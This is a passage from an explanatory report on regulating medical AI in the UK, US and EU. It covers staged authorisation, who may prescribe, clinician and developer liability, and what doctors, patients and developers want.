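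The British rules may change soon. An independent commission that the MHRA set up published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. Under its main proposal, new models would first be used under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation with evidence from real use, with monitoring throughout their use. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to learner drivers' L-plates. The commission also wants a public record of safety problems and stronger powers for the regulator, including fines. The government has yet to respond, according to MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026).

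Like Utah's three phases, staged authorisation would suit products that change every few months, but a small first stage could miss rare, serious errors.

### Who may prescribe

Device approval does not allow a program to prescribe, so Utah's pilots needed a state waiver. UK law reserves prescribing for doctors and other qualified professionals, such as some nurses and pharmacists. Each EU country decides which professions may prescribe.

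Companies therefore have a licensed person do the final check. At K Health, according to Vedadi and colleagues, no prescription goes out until a clinician has explicitly reviewed it. The rules set no minimum review time, so a doctor who approves 40 AI-written prescriptions in ten minutes may comply with the law while adding almost no protection.

### Who is liable

#### When a clinician uses the AI

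In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers and judges, published a statement on harm caused by AI under the law of England and Wales. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the taskforce concluded that existing law can largely handle such cases without a special regime. The statement is guidance, and courts have yet to test much of it.

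*UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), by the law firm Clyde & Co, applies the taskforce's statement to medicine. The usual standard, known as the Bolam test after a 1957 case, still governs a doctor's decisions. A doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have acted in the same way, provided their view stands up to logical scrutiny.

Suppose an AI advises a GP that a patient's chest pain is muscular, the GP agrees, and the patient has a heart attack. The GP cannot simply blame the software. A court would ask whether responsible GPs would have relied on that advice for that patient, and whether this GP took a proper history and examined the patient. If the GP skipped the examination because the AI's advice sounded certain, the patient's claim would be strong.

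A GP who ignored an AI's warning of a heart attack would have a defence if responsible colleagues would also have discounted it, for instance because the software raises dozens of false alarms a day. The defence weakens as such tools become normal. *'Liability for AI Harms' Legal Statement published*, from the barristers' chambers 5RB, lists possible negligence for *not* using AI among the subjects the statement covers. A recorded warning could also be used as evidence against the GP, and clinicians who use such tools, like those at Penda, do not fully heed many warnings.

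For now, the law probably gives GPs more reason to ignore unusual AI advice than to follow it, because accepted practice rarely includes relying on a language model. This protects patients when the AI is wrong, but it also reinforces the habit of ignoring correct advice, which reduced doctors' accuracy the most in several experiments.

Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* explains that an employer can be liable for staff who use AI wrongfully. An NHS trust, the body that runs a hospital, owes patients a duty it cannot pass on to others, so it cannot avoid a claim by blaming the developer's defective tool. It may still be able to recover money from the developer, depending on the contract.

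In the United States, state law mostly governs malpractice. The federal exemption for decision support complicates liability because it assumes that the professional can check each recommendation. After an error, a developer whose product qualifies can cite that assumption, and the doctor can reply that nobody could check so many recommendations in a working day.

#### When there is no clinician

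A patient who follows a chatbot's advice without involving a clinician can bring a claim only against the developer. In England the claim could rest on negligence, product liability or other grounds, and the patient would have to prove that the advice caused the harm. This is difficult if the patient might have got worse anyway or no longer has a record of the conversation.

EU law is about to become more favourable to such patients. A 2024 directive extends product liability to software, including AI, so claimants will not need to prove fault. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Claimants must still show that the product was defective, which is hard to do with a chatbot that gives good advice most of the time and carries a warning.

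### What doctors, patients and developers want

American doctors' groups want developers to take more responsibility. In comments to the FDA, provider organisations argued that the makers of generative AI medical devices are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The AMA, the largest American doctors' association, called for oversight in proportion to risk.

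The argument is strong for errors a doctor cannot detect, such as a summary that omits something the patient typed, but weaker for a plan the doctor has read and approved. Doctors' organisations also insist that AI should not act without a physician, and it is hard to argue that physicians are the essential safeguard but should not answer for the errors that get past them.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents AI developers as well as healthcare systems, supports regulating devices according to their independence and the seriousness of errors. It opposes including software that does not meet the legal definition of a device. This position would leave the regulation of general chatbots, the AI products most patients use, largely unchanged. Google's researchers are more cautious about AMIE and designed the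 sign-off system so that a licensed physician stays accountable.

British patients seem open to AI under certain conditions. The Health Foundation, a charity, held workshops for the commission with 78 members of the public, who put accuracy first and considered human oversight essential. Henrietta Hughes, a GP and England's Patient Safety Commissioner, said patients want to know when AI is in use, want it to support clinicians rather than replace them, and want clear accountability. In Digital Health's *One in four UK patients using AI and social media* (2025), Rachel Power of the Patients Association said people turn to chatbots because they want "timely information in a system under real pressure". In the same article, the MHRA advises that chatbots should not replace professionals, but this is of little help to people who cannot get an appointment.

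*Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, warns that a person can remain nominally responsible for a decision the system has in practice already made. HTN reports that the commission wants contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers to state which risks each side controls, partly so that frontline staff do not bear the whole burden. For a GP practice buying a sign-off system, the contract could set a minimum review time per patient, require the developer to report changes to the model, and specify who pays if the software leaves a red flag out of the note. Without such terms, a GP who signs off 36 patients a session would be responsible for decisions they had little time to make.
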